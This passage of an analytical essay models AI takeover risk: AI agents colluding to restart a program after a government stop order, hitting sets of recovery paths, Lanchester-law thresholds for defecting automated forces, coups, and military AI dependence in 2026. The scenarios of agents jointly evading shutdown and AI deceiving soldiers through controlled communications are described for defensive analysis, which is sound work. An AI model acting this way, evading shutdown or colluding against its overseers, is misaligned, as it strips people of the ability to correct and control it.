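Sahoo and Shenk imagined five AI agents running a military computing system, one each for planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and restarting failed services. The government orders a dangerous program to be stopped. No agent can defeat that order alone, but two can do it together. The scheduler labels the program as critical and makes a standby copy that the stop order does not cover, and the restarting agent starts the copy. Both agents act within their permissions. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, ten can get the program running again. An inspector who checked each agent separately, from the normal starting state, would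 find nothing wrong.

All ten groups include the restarting agent, so removing its power to restart programs would block them all. A set that contains at least one member of every group is called a hitting set. A defender can decide where to intervene by finding the smallest hitting set, which here is the restarting agent alone.

The same idea can be turned against the defender. Sahoo and Shenk remark that dividing power among institutions helps only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery. To test this, list every recovery path and the systems each path needs. A defection blocks a path if it takes away at least one necessary system. If the paths are *P*₁ to *P*ₘ, the number to find is

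h = the size of the smallest set X that shares at least one system with every path P₁, …, Pₘ.

A low *h* means that a few defections would be enough to leave people with no way back.

Suppose a government wants to shut down a defecting AI in a data centre and has four ways of doing it. All of them rely on the same AI-run communications provider:

| Recovery path | Systems it needs |
|---|---|
| Soldiers occupy the building | Army planning software, communications provider |
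| Police seal it off and remove the staff who help the AI | Police dispatch system, communications provider |
| The grid operator cuts the electricity | Grid control system, communications provider |
| The hosting company revokes the AI's access | Identity system, communications provider |

The shared provider appears in every row, so *h* is 1. If it defects, all four paths close, even though the army, police, grid and hosting company still have loyal software. Without the shared provider, four separate systems would have to defect to block all the paths.

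If the grid operator has a separate radio network that uses no AI, the provider's defection no longer blocks that path. The grid control system would have to defect as well, so *h* rises to 2. If engineers can also open the breakers by hand, the path needs no AI system, so no combination of AI defections can block it and no hitting set exists. One recovery path that uses no AI is therefore worth more than many that do. The manual path works only if the engineers can reach the site and know what to do, and if the data centre cannot run for months on its own generators.

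The count also depends on which systems are treated as separate. If the communications provider and the grid control system run the same model, one flaw could compromise both, so it is safer to count them as one. Sahoo and Shenk apply this rule to suppliers, treating two brands that depend on the same underlying control system as a single point of failure. An analyst should therefore calculate *h* several times, counting separate programs, then separate models, then separate companies or login systems, and pay most attention to the lowest result.

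Full recovery requires more than stopping an AI for an hour. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, civilians with good information and secure access could halt the forbidden program, but other agents could restart it repeatedly. The halt lasted only if the civilians had removed the power to restart programs by the time they halted this one. Old records could also weaken the system. If a routine audit had put a mark on the record of the official who issued the stop, two agents could do what had previously taken three. A network that passed inspection last year may therefore be easier to defeat now, even if no AI has been added.

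The main weakness of this method is its list of recovery paths. If analysts forget a path, they will make the situation look worse than it is, and if they overlook a shared supplier, they will make it look better. The method also treats a path as either open or blocked, when in practice it may be slow or only half effective. A low *h* does not show that the defections are likely. Sahoo and Shenk worked out their results by hand for an invented system whose agents follow fixed rules, so the results show what certain permissions allow but give no evidence that real AI agents would use them this way. They think such measures suit the permissions of a particular computing platform and say that nobody could calculate them for a whole country. The number of possible groups of agents grows too quickly, from 31 with five agents to more than a billion with thirty. A government could still apply the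 test to a short list of the paths it would rely on in an emergency.

### Delegated and captured control

An AI could also gain control that nobody gave it by breaking into other systems, and then the official degree of automation would understate the real exposure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that it may also influence a person who has the authority it lacks. Contracts and permission lists show the control people have delegated, but captured control may not appear anywhere until somebody uses it.

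Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise governments to judge an AI system by where it operates, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. Their description of the "state of vulnerability" in which a loss of control becomes possible also includes access that an advanced AI could acquire for itself. They warn that an AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access.

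If people have delegated a share *d* of some capability to AI, and the AI could seize a share *c* of the rest, its total exposure is

e = d + (1 − d)c.

If 30 percent is delegated and a fifth of the remainder is open to capture, exposure is 44 percent. The share open to capture, *c*, is hard to estimate because it changes as AI systems get better at hacking and defenders repair their networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though the network had no active defenders.

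Captured control is usually worth less than delegated control. An AI that breaks into the radio of a crewed tank may cut the crew off or send them false orders, but it cannot drive the tank. Steckler thinks the armed forces are well protected against this because most American military equipment is physically secured, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

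This is a strong reason to keep *c* low for weapons that need crews. It is less reassuring for the systems that direct those crews and supply them with fuel and ammunition, since a helicopter that is safe from hackers still can't fly without fuel. Analysts should therefore keep separate figures for what an AI could turn against people and what it could only stop them from using.

Intrusion also makes it harder to find a recovery path that is free of AI. In the earlier example, the grid operator's separate radio network counted as safe because no AI ran it. If an AI could break into the computers that manage the network, those computers belong on the list of systems that could block the path, along with the communications provider.

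## How large a share of armed force would have to defect

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in a battle of attrition. His square law gives a rough estimate of what share of an army would have to turn on people before the rest could no longer defeat the defectors. Many real battles do not follow the law, so the estimate only illustrates which quantities matter and roughly how much.

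### Lanchester's square law

The derivation here adapts the one in MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005). Suppose *H* human-staffed units fight *A* automated units, and every unit can see and shoot at every enemy. In each hour a human-staffed unit destroys *e* enemy units, and an automated unit destroys *r* times as many. The two sides then lose units at the rates

dH/dt = −reA and dA/dt = −eH.

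Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *H* dH = *rA* dA, which integrates to

H² − rA² = constant.

Each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. If the people's strength is greater than the machines' at the start, it stays greater, so the number of people fighting, *H*, can never reach zero and people win. If it is smaller, the machines win. Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many units and the other has units three times as effective. The larger army wins because its strength is four against three.

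Now suppose that every automated unit in an army defects. If the defectors make up a share *s* of the whole force, they win when *rs*² > (1 − *s*)², or

s > 1 / (1 + √r).

If the machines are as effective as human-staffed units, half the force has to defect. If they are four times as effective, a third is enough, and if they are nine times as effective, a quarter. Even if they were a hundred times as effective, about 9 percent of the force would have to defect.

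Defectors who only just pass the threshold would lose most of their machines. In an army of 100 units with *r* = 4, 34 defecting machines would destroy the 66 human-staffed units but have only about eight left. Forty defectors would have 26 left, and fifty would have 43. People would also take heavy losses in a narrow win. If 30 machines defected, people would beat them with about 36 of their 70 units remaining.

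### When human units lose their AI support

The calculation so far has human-staffed units fighting as well after the defection as before it. In practice they may rely on AI for intelligence, communications or supplies, and would fight worse without it. If *D* is the share of their effectiveness that depends on AI, *r* rises to *r*/(1 − *D*). When human units lose half their effectiveness, machines that were four times as effective become eight times as effective, and the threshold falls from 33 to 26 percent.

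| Machines' initial advantage (*r*) | Human units keep full effectiveness | They keep half | They keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| 9 | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| 100 | 9% | 7% | 3% |

An army can become easier to defeat without buying any armed robots if its human-staffed units come to depend on AI. If machines are no more effective than those units, but the units lose nine-tenths of their effectiveness without AI, defectors need only a quarter of the force to defeat the rest.

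MacKay's treatment of support troops gives some idea of how large the loss might be. He assumes that a fighting unit's effectiveness grows with the ratio of support units to fighting units, raised to a power κ. Nobody has measured κ directly, but it can be estimated from the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, in which the Allies had about 0.8 support units for every fighting unit. If that was the best possible ratio for them, κ was about 0.89, and losing half the support would have left each fighting unit with about 54 percent of its effectiveness. The formula also implies that a unit with no support has no effectiveness, which is too pessimistic for the first day of a war but may be roughly right after a month.

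The defecting machines can lose support too. If the people who supplied their fuel and repairs refused to continue, the machines' advantage might fall from 4 to 2, and the threshold would rise to 41 percent.

### When only some machines defect

If half or fewer of the automated units defect, at least as many equally capable machines stay loyal. These can match the defectors, and the human-staffed units give the loyal side the advantage.

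MacKay's rule for mixed forces shows how many more would have to turn. The strength of a mixed force is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Let *a* be the automated share of the army, let *d* be the share of the whole army that defects, and count a human-staffed unit's effectiveness as 1. Before the split, the average effectiveness of the army is

m = 1 + a(r − 1).

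The defectors have strength *rd*². The loyal side keeps a share 1 − *d* of the units and *m* − *rd* of the total effectiveness, so its strength is (*m* − *rd*)(1 − *d*). The defectors win when *rd*² exceeds that product, which simplifies to

d > m / (m + r).

If AI runs 80 percent of the army and *r* is 4, then *m* is 3.4 and the defectors need 46 percent of the whole force, or 57 percent of the machines.

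This result depends on the loyal machines staying in the fight. In one of the scenarios in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, an attacker hacks many military systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. People might also ground every machine because they could not tell which were loyal. If all the non-defecting machines stop, the defectors face only the human-staffed units, and they win once *d* exceeds (1 − *a*)/√*r*. The difference between the two cases is very large in a heavily automated army. With *r* = 4, these are the fractions of the machines that would have to defect:

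| Automated share of the army | If the other machines fight for people | If the other machines stop |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | all | all |
| 40% | 89% | 75% |
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 33% |
| 80% | 57% | 13% |
| 90% | 53% | 6% |

Whether machines fail together can therefore matter as much as how many there are. Suppose an army is 80 percent automated and each supplier's machines have a 10 percent chance of defecting in some crisis. If one supplier built all the machines, people have a 10 percent chance of losing the army. If ten suppliers each built a tenth of them and each supplier's machines fail independently of the others', people lose the army only if machines from at least six suppliers defect, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening. This army is safer than one that is 40 percent automated with copies of a single model, which still has a 10 percent chance of losing to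 its own machines.

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers. This calculation supports that advice unless people respond to any defection by grounding all the other machines. In that case, two defecting suppliers out of ten are enough to win, and the chance of that is 26 percent, which makes ten suppliers worse than one. Having several suppliers helps only if commanders can quickly tell which machines are still loyal and are willing to keep using them.

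Real suppliers are also less independent than this example assumes, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Machines from separate suppliers might still take orders from one control node. Karnofsky's doubts about a balance of power, in his Cold Takes essay, were about AI systems that coordinate against people. If a large fraction of the systems stayed loyal and people could identify them, that balance would help a great deal.

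MacKay's mixed-force rule assumes that the enemy fires on human-staffed and automated units in proportion to their numbers. Defectors would probably target the loyal automated units first because they are more dangerous, so the fractions in the middle column may be somewhat too high.

### How well the law fits real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima in 1945, where about 73,000 American troops attacked an island held by 21,500 Japanese. J. H. Engel first fitted the law to American casualty records in 1954. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022), a master's thesis, tested it again with modern computing. The law fitted the daily number of Americans still in action with an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect match.

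Each defender was about five times as effective as an attacker, so the defenders would have needed about 31 percent of all the troops on the island to win. They had 23 percent. Their advantage came partly from caves, concrete bunkers and mortars already aimed at the beaches. The ratio *r* therefore depends on the situation as well as the equipment, and the same machine may have a much higher *r* when defending a data centre than when attacking a barracks.

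Iwo Jima is weaker evidence for the square law than the close match suggests. There are no daily records of Japanese strength, so those figures are reconstructions. Lanchester's linear law, in which strength rises in direct proportion to numbers, also scored above 0.90, and Stymfal found a fairly wide range of other formulas that scored above 0.99. American losses per Japanese defender varied greatly from day to day and tended to fall, although the square law assumes a constant rate.

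Other land battles fit worse. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily records from both sides and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected both the linear and the square law for the Ardennes. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the historian Christopher Lawrence counted nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. An analysis on the institute's site also found that the ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly.

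Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, suggest that the law fails at Kursk because the armies' effectiveness varied as they used terrain and changed their tactics. MacKay expected a poor fit, because the law describes one continuous mêlée and most large battles are a series of smaller fights. He adds that teachers of military tactics still value the model, mainly because it prompts careful thought about how the conditions of a fight affect its outcome. The model is still widely used, and according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), analysts have applied it to the war in Ukraine.

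If the square law is wrong, the thresholds may well be too high. Under the linear law, defectors win once their share exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), which is 20 percent for machines four times as effective, 10 percent at nine times, and 1 percent at a hundred times. MacKay also cites an analysis of a range of battles in which strength rose roughly as the 0.7th power of numbers. With that exponent, the threshold for *r* = 4 is about 12 percent. The square law gives numbers more weight than these alternatives do, so it favours people when the machines are better but fewer.

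The gap is widest for very capable machines. One of MacKay's variants describes a small, highly effective force whose units find targets easily, facing a huge force that mostly cannot bring its weapons to bear. If the machines are a hundred times as effective as human-staffed units but make up only 5 units in 100, they lose under the ordinary square law, with a strength of 2,500 against 9,025. In MacKay's variant, the 95 human-staffed units are down to about seven by the time the machines have lost half their number. The machines then win even if the rest of the battle follows the square law. Nobody knows which of these rules would best describe a war against AI-run forces, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

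### Surprise, geography, stockpiles and nuclear weapons

Lanchester's equations begin when both sides are ready to fight. A defection would probably begin with a surprise, and some human-staffed units might never get into action. If only a fraction *w* of them do, the threshold falls to

s > w / (w + √r).

With *r* = 4, losing half the human-staffed units at the outset lowers the threshold from 33 to 20 percent. Keeping all of them but halving their effectiveness lowers it only to 26 percent, because a force's strength grows with the square of the number of units but only in proportion to their effectiveness.

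Geography can divide a force that would win if it fought together. MacKay shows that an army loses strength in proportion to the number of groups it splits into, if the enemy can beat them one at a time. Suppose five countries have equal armies, and one army is wholly automated, with machines four times as effective as human-staffed units. If the machines defect and the other four armies attack them together, the four armies win and keep nearly seven-eighths of their forces. If the four armies fight one after another, they lose the first three battles and draw the fourth, with nothing left on either side. The example quantifies Christiano's worry about disunity, since defection by only 20 percent of the total force is enough to destroy the other four armies when they fight separately.

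Distance can also hinder the machines, because defecting units at dozens of bases have to come together before they can use their combined strength. But an army that is only 10 percent automated might have most of its machines near the capital, where they could outmatch the units around them for the first few days.

The law also assumes that every unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. A drone that has used up its missiles cannot fire again until someone reloads it, so in a long war, control of depots and factories could matter more than the initial split of forces.

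Counting the units that defect cannot give a valid threshold if the defection includes nuclear weapons, because a few units could then do most of the damage.

### Why a few soldiers can win a coup

In a coup, a small part of an army can overthrow the government if most of the rest does nothing. According to Forethought, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Under any of Lanchester's laws, ten soldiers would have no chance against an army that fought back.

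Forethought concludes that AI could make a coup possible even if the army were not fully automated. Controlling a few automated battalions might be enough if the plotters could keep everyone else out of the fight. Under the formula for surprise with *r* = 4, defectors need 33 percent of the force if every human-staffed unit resists, 11 percent if a quarter resist, and about 5 percent if a tenth resist.

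Forethought chose these two coups to show that small forces can succeed, so they can't be used to estimate how often small groups try and fail. Naunihal Singh studied both successful and failed coups in *Seizing Power* (2014), using a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He explains coups as coordination games in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side, and the side that most officers join wins.

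The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is likely to succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Australian Outlook's review describes how plotters try to make success look inevitable by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". The bluff comes true if enough officers believe it. Singh also found that coups led from higher ranks succeed more often.

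Forethought lists other reasons soldiers stand aside, including fear of bloodshed, political pressure, intimidation, and not knowing what is happening until it is too late. It also notes that mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation makes resistance easier to coordinate.

### Whether human units would stand aside for machines

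Officers who give in to an ordinary coup can usually expect to go on serving in the army, under a different president. They might expect far worse from machines. Suppose that resistance fails unless a particular commander joins, and has a chance *p* of succeeding if the commander does. Let *L* be the cost to the commander of fighting and losing, and *S* the cost of living under whoever takes power. Resisting is better when

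p > 1 − S/L.

If living under a new junta is a fifth as bad as fighting and losing, the commander should resist only when the chance of success is above 80 percent. If living under the machines would be nine-tenths as bad as fighting and losing, a 10 percent chance is enough. If it would be just as bad, any chance of success is enough.

There is some evidence that incentives of this kind matter. Many rulers set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, to protect themselves from the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) uses statistical evidence from many countries and 16 case studies to show that these forces make coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for units to coordinate. Soldiers with no future under the machines would also have a strong reason to resist. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing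 How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports De Bruin's later finding that a second armed force also raises the risk that a coup escalates, so more resistance could mean a longer and bloodier war.

Some other reasons for standing aside would also be weaker. Soldiers who refuse to fire on their comrades may be willing to fire on a drone. The machines would lack the rank and personal ties that help senior plotters win over other officers, and they would probably have little popular support.

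All of this assumes that soldiers know they are facing machines that have turned against people. An AI that ran the army's communications could make each unit believe that the others had surrendered, or that its orders still came from the government. Forethought warns that AI systems with hidden loyalties could mislead their opponents with bad technical and strategic advice. Singh's plotters must bluff to gain this kind of influence over what officers believe, but an army might give it to an AI in peacetime. Radios and couriers that do not depend on AI would carry orders and also let commanders find out that others were still fighting.

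AI systems could also gain power through a human coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which people stage a successful coup using AI systems they wrongly believe to be loyal, and the systems later take power for themselves. Officers might stand aside for a general they know and discover only afterwards that no one controlled the general's AI systems. The evidence from coups would then apply almost directly, because the soldiers would be facing what looked like an ordinary human coup.

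A coup can succeed without being irresistible. Ten soldiers can take over a government because the rest of the army then obeys its new rulers. Machines could not count on that obedience. Suppose 10 of an army's 100 units are automated, with *r* = 4, and all ten defect. If 15 human-staffed units resist and the other 75 stay in their barracks, the machines win the battle with about seven units left. The 75 unused units then have about 32 times the machines' remaining strength. They could retake control whenever their commanders decided to act together, unless the machines had disarmed them first.

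## How far armed forces depend on AI in 2026, and what speeds or slows it

In late 2026, armed forces use AI mainly to find targets and to steer drones over the last stretch of an attack. People still give the orders, fly most of the drones, and launch and repair nearly all of them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines what keeps the American military from becoming heavily automated. It draws on Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with Pentagon officials, drone makers and members of the Ukrainian armed forces.

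### Targeting

The US military processes many of its targets with Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, which recognises objects in images, and has recently added large language models. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

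Losing Claude alone would therefore cost 80 percent of this capacity. Losing the computer vision as well would cost at least 98 percent.

American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Computer vision without Claude could have processed nearly three times as many, so losing Claude might have reduced the number of strikes only slightly or not at all. Without any AI, staff could have processed fewer than 100 targets a day, and the number of strikes would have fallen by at least 70 percent. This assumes that each strike needs one newly processed target and that staff could still work as fast as they did before AI. If their skills had faded, the drop would have been larger, though extra analysts would have reduced it.

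Even a 70 percent drop might matter less than it sounds. Steckler notes that the enormous bombardment of Iran did not readily produce favourable strategic results. In a war against defecting AI systems, many of the most important targets would be data centres, power stations and factories whose locations are already known. Human staff could plan attacks on those at their pre-Maven pace. They would need Maven much more if they had to find thousands of moving drones.

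### Drones and their pilots

Russia and Ukraine produce millions of unmanned vehicles a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Many now carry software that can steer them at the end of the flight. Once the pilot picks a target on the screen, the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming breaks the connection. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

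The software is simple but makes a large difference. According to a 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes were still not very precise. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller improvement in strike accuracy, from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. Together, these estimates imply that a drone force would lose between about 40 and 90 percent of its successful strikes if the software stopped working.

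An army could make up part of the loss by flying more drones, or by controlling them through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the drone needs no AI to withstand it, and Ukrainian units are using more and more of these drones. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100 and beat every American entry.

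Steckler concludes that "all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot", and often a whole crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, and one analyst attributed at least 80 percent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules for $300 per drone, called the state of drone swarms "overstated". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration.

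The main technical obstacle is that a cheap drone can't carry much computing power. The best object-detection models that fit on such small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about what they see, for instance to tell a wrecked tank from a working one, are far too slow to use in battle.

The software on these drones also has no plans of its own and could not agree with other systems to rebel. It could join a defection only if something more capable corrupted it, perhaps through an update.

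### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Steckler's statement about pilots is slightly too strong. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the New York Times that no pilot had guided it. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its software then chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

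The drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer, but no antenna that would let an operator control it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of target it would attack.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but the drone could have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing its own target. The evidence that it chose its target is the code, which Ukrainian experts examined and described. The reporters saw and photographed two similar drones, though apparently not the one that killed the three people, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its products.

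Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight during a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister. Three days after the Zaporizhzhia strike, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya drone.

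On 2 December, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but the drones over Kyiv may have only steered themselves. An analyst she cites thinks Russia is using daytime attacks like this one to calibrate its AI guidance. Some of these systems run on a single-board computer that costs about $100, so hardware prices will not hold back autonomous drones for long.

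So far, autonomy handles a small part of these attacks. People chose the petrol station, prepared the drone and launched it. A drone with no antenna would also be hard for a rogue AI to use, because the AI could not send it new orders in flight. The AI would have to corrupt the drone before launch, and after that people could not recall it.

### Ground robots, repairs and command

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day and more than four times as many as in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Others evacuated the wounded, laid or cleared mines, or attacked Russian positions. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) had already described a front line increasingly held by machines.

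Ukraine's defence ministry does not separate self-driving robots from remotely steered ones when it counts missions. Steckler found that the vast majority of unmanned vehicles in the war, both on land and in the air, are far from autonomous. Ukrainian brigades still depend heavily on the robots, because Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The army could not simply go back to trucks if the robots stopped. A force can therefore lose the option of returning to crewed vehicles before it hands any decisions to AI.

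People still do the maintenance. They inspect aircraft before flights and replace parts. They also adapt new software to drones that may be handmade or 3D-printed, which can take hours of engineering work. The catapults that launch larger drones in Ukraine break after about twenty launches. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake. On a crewed ship, a crew member cleans it out. There is no obvious way yet to do this on an unmanned ship, and an AI that captured a fleet of them would face the same problem.

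Humans also remain in command, though perhaps less securely. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room to argue about what is appropriate. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for a commander to approve a strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. In 2024, the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. In 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

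Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours that one officer can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide them into smaller units with their own commanders. A swarm of robots, he said, could coordinate without those intermediate layers. That would also remove the human discretion that Torges described.

### Replacing Claude

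In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, in a rare test of how easily a military can stop using a model. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August.

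Tech Times reported that in June officials were testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini in the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By 11 September the original deadline had passed, and the Pentagon was poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

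The Pentagon stopped using Claude around the beginning of October, eight months after Hegseth's decision. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven. The article puts the delay at about two months, but its dates imply little more than one, which agrees with Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

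The legal fight has continued after the software went out of use. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the Pentagon's victory on 25 September. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court in October to reconsider, warning that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor.

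Eight months is a poor estimate of how long the Pentagon would need to stop using Claude in an emergency. If officials had believed that Claude was sabotaging their operations, they could have cut it off much sooner and accepted slower work. They had no such fear, so they kept it running while they prepared replacements. Still, the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after formally calling it a danger, which shows how reluctant an institution can be to lose a useful system.

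It was also an easier test than a joint defection would be, because the Pentagon replaced one AI with others. In a joint defection, those might fail too. A better test would be to switch off every general-purpose model during a large exercise and see how much of the work the staff could still do.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his example. He thinks that a total war with an equally strong opponent such as China would weaken most of them, but that some would remain however urgent the need.

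| Barrier | How it slows automation | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones lack computing power, sensors and good training data | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers favour the crewed equipment on which they built their careers | Resistance persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucracy | Slow buying rules and divided responsibilities | Procedures speed up |
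| Politics | Congress protects old programmes, and the public distrusts autonomous weapons | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | The US lacks cheap labour and depends on China for batteries, rare earths and simple chips | Output rises, but shortages of key parts continue |
| Testing | Weapons must work in realistic combat conditions | Tests get shorter, but commanders still demand some reliability |
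| Integration | Units need training, spare parts, new tactics and a way to share airspace | Remains very complex |
| Oversight | People must approve the use of force | Approval gets faster, but commanders probably keep the authority |

The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how these barriers combine. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could. Its controls added work for crews who were already busy. Some units deployed without their Shadows. Yet the Army kept the programme from 2014 until 2025, partly because its culture rewarded officers who reported success. Steckler's own squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the programme.

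The Replicator programme had more political support but did little better. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

Some of Steckler's other examples suggest that the barriers can fall quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent without waiting for a major war. Change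 has been fastest for cheap drones that a soldier can throw away if they don't work. None of these examples involved giving AI command of a large force.

### The case against a takeover of existing weapons

Steckler built on this research in his October 2026 essay against AI takeover scenarios, arguing that people who expect AI to seize the American arsenal underestimate its size and overestimate how much of it software can control. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases in about 80 foreign countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Almost all of this equipment is guarded, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet.

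Steckler says that before AI could take control of such a force, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that does not yet exist. The military has been slow to replace old equipment in the past. Some Army units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made cavalry obsolete. The systems that controlled American nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

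He accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome, but thinks it unlikely that all of them will be. The process would also take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger.

Steckler's argument about existing weapons is convincing for 2026, since an AI that controlled every computer on the internet still could not load a shell into a howitzer. His argument from the number of obstacles is weaker because the obstacles are not independent. If five independent obstacles each had a 50 percent chance of being removed, the chance of all five being removed would be about 3 percent. But if one major war would remove all five, that chance would be at least as high as the chance of the war. Steckler's own analysis suggests that war would weaken most of the obstacles together, although the industrial ones would last longer.

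### Competitive pressure

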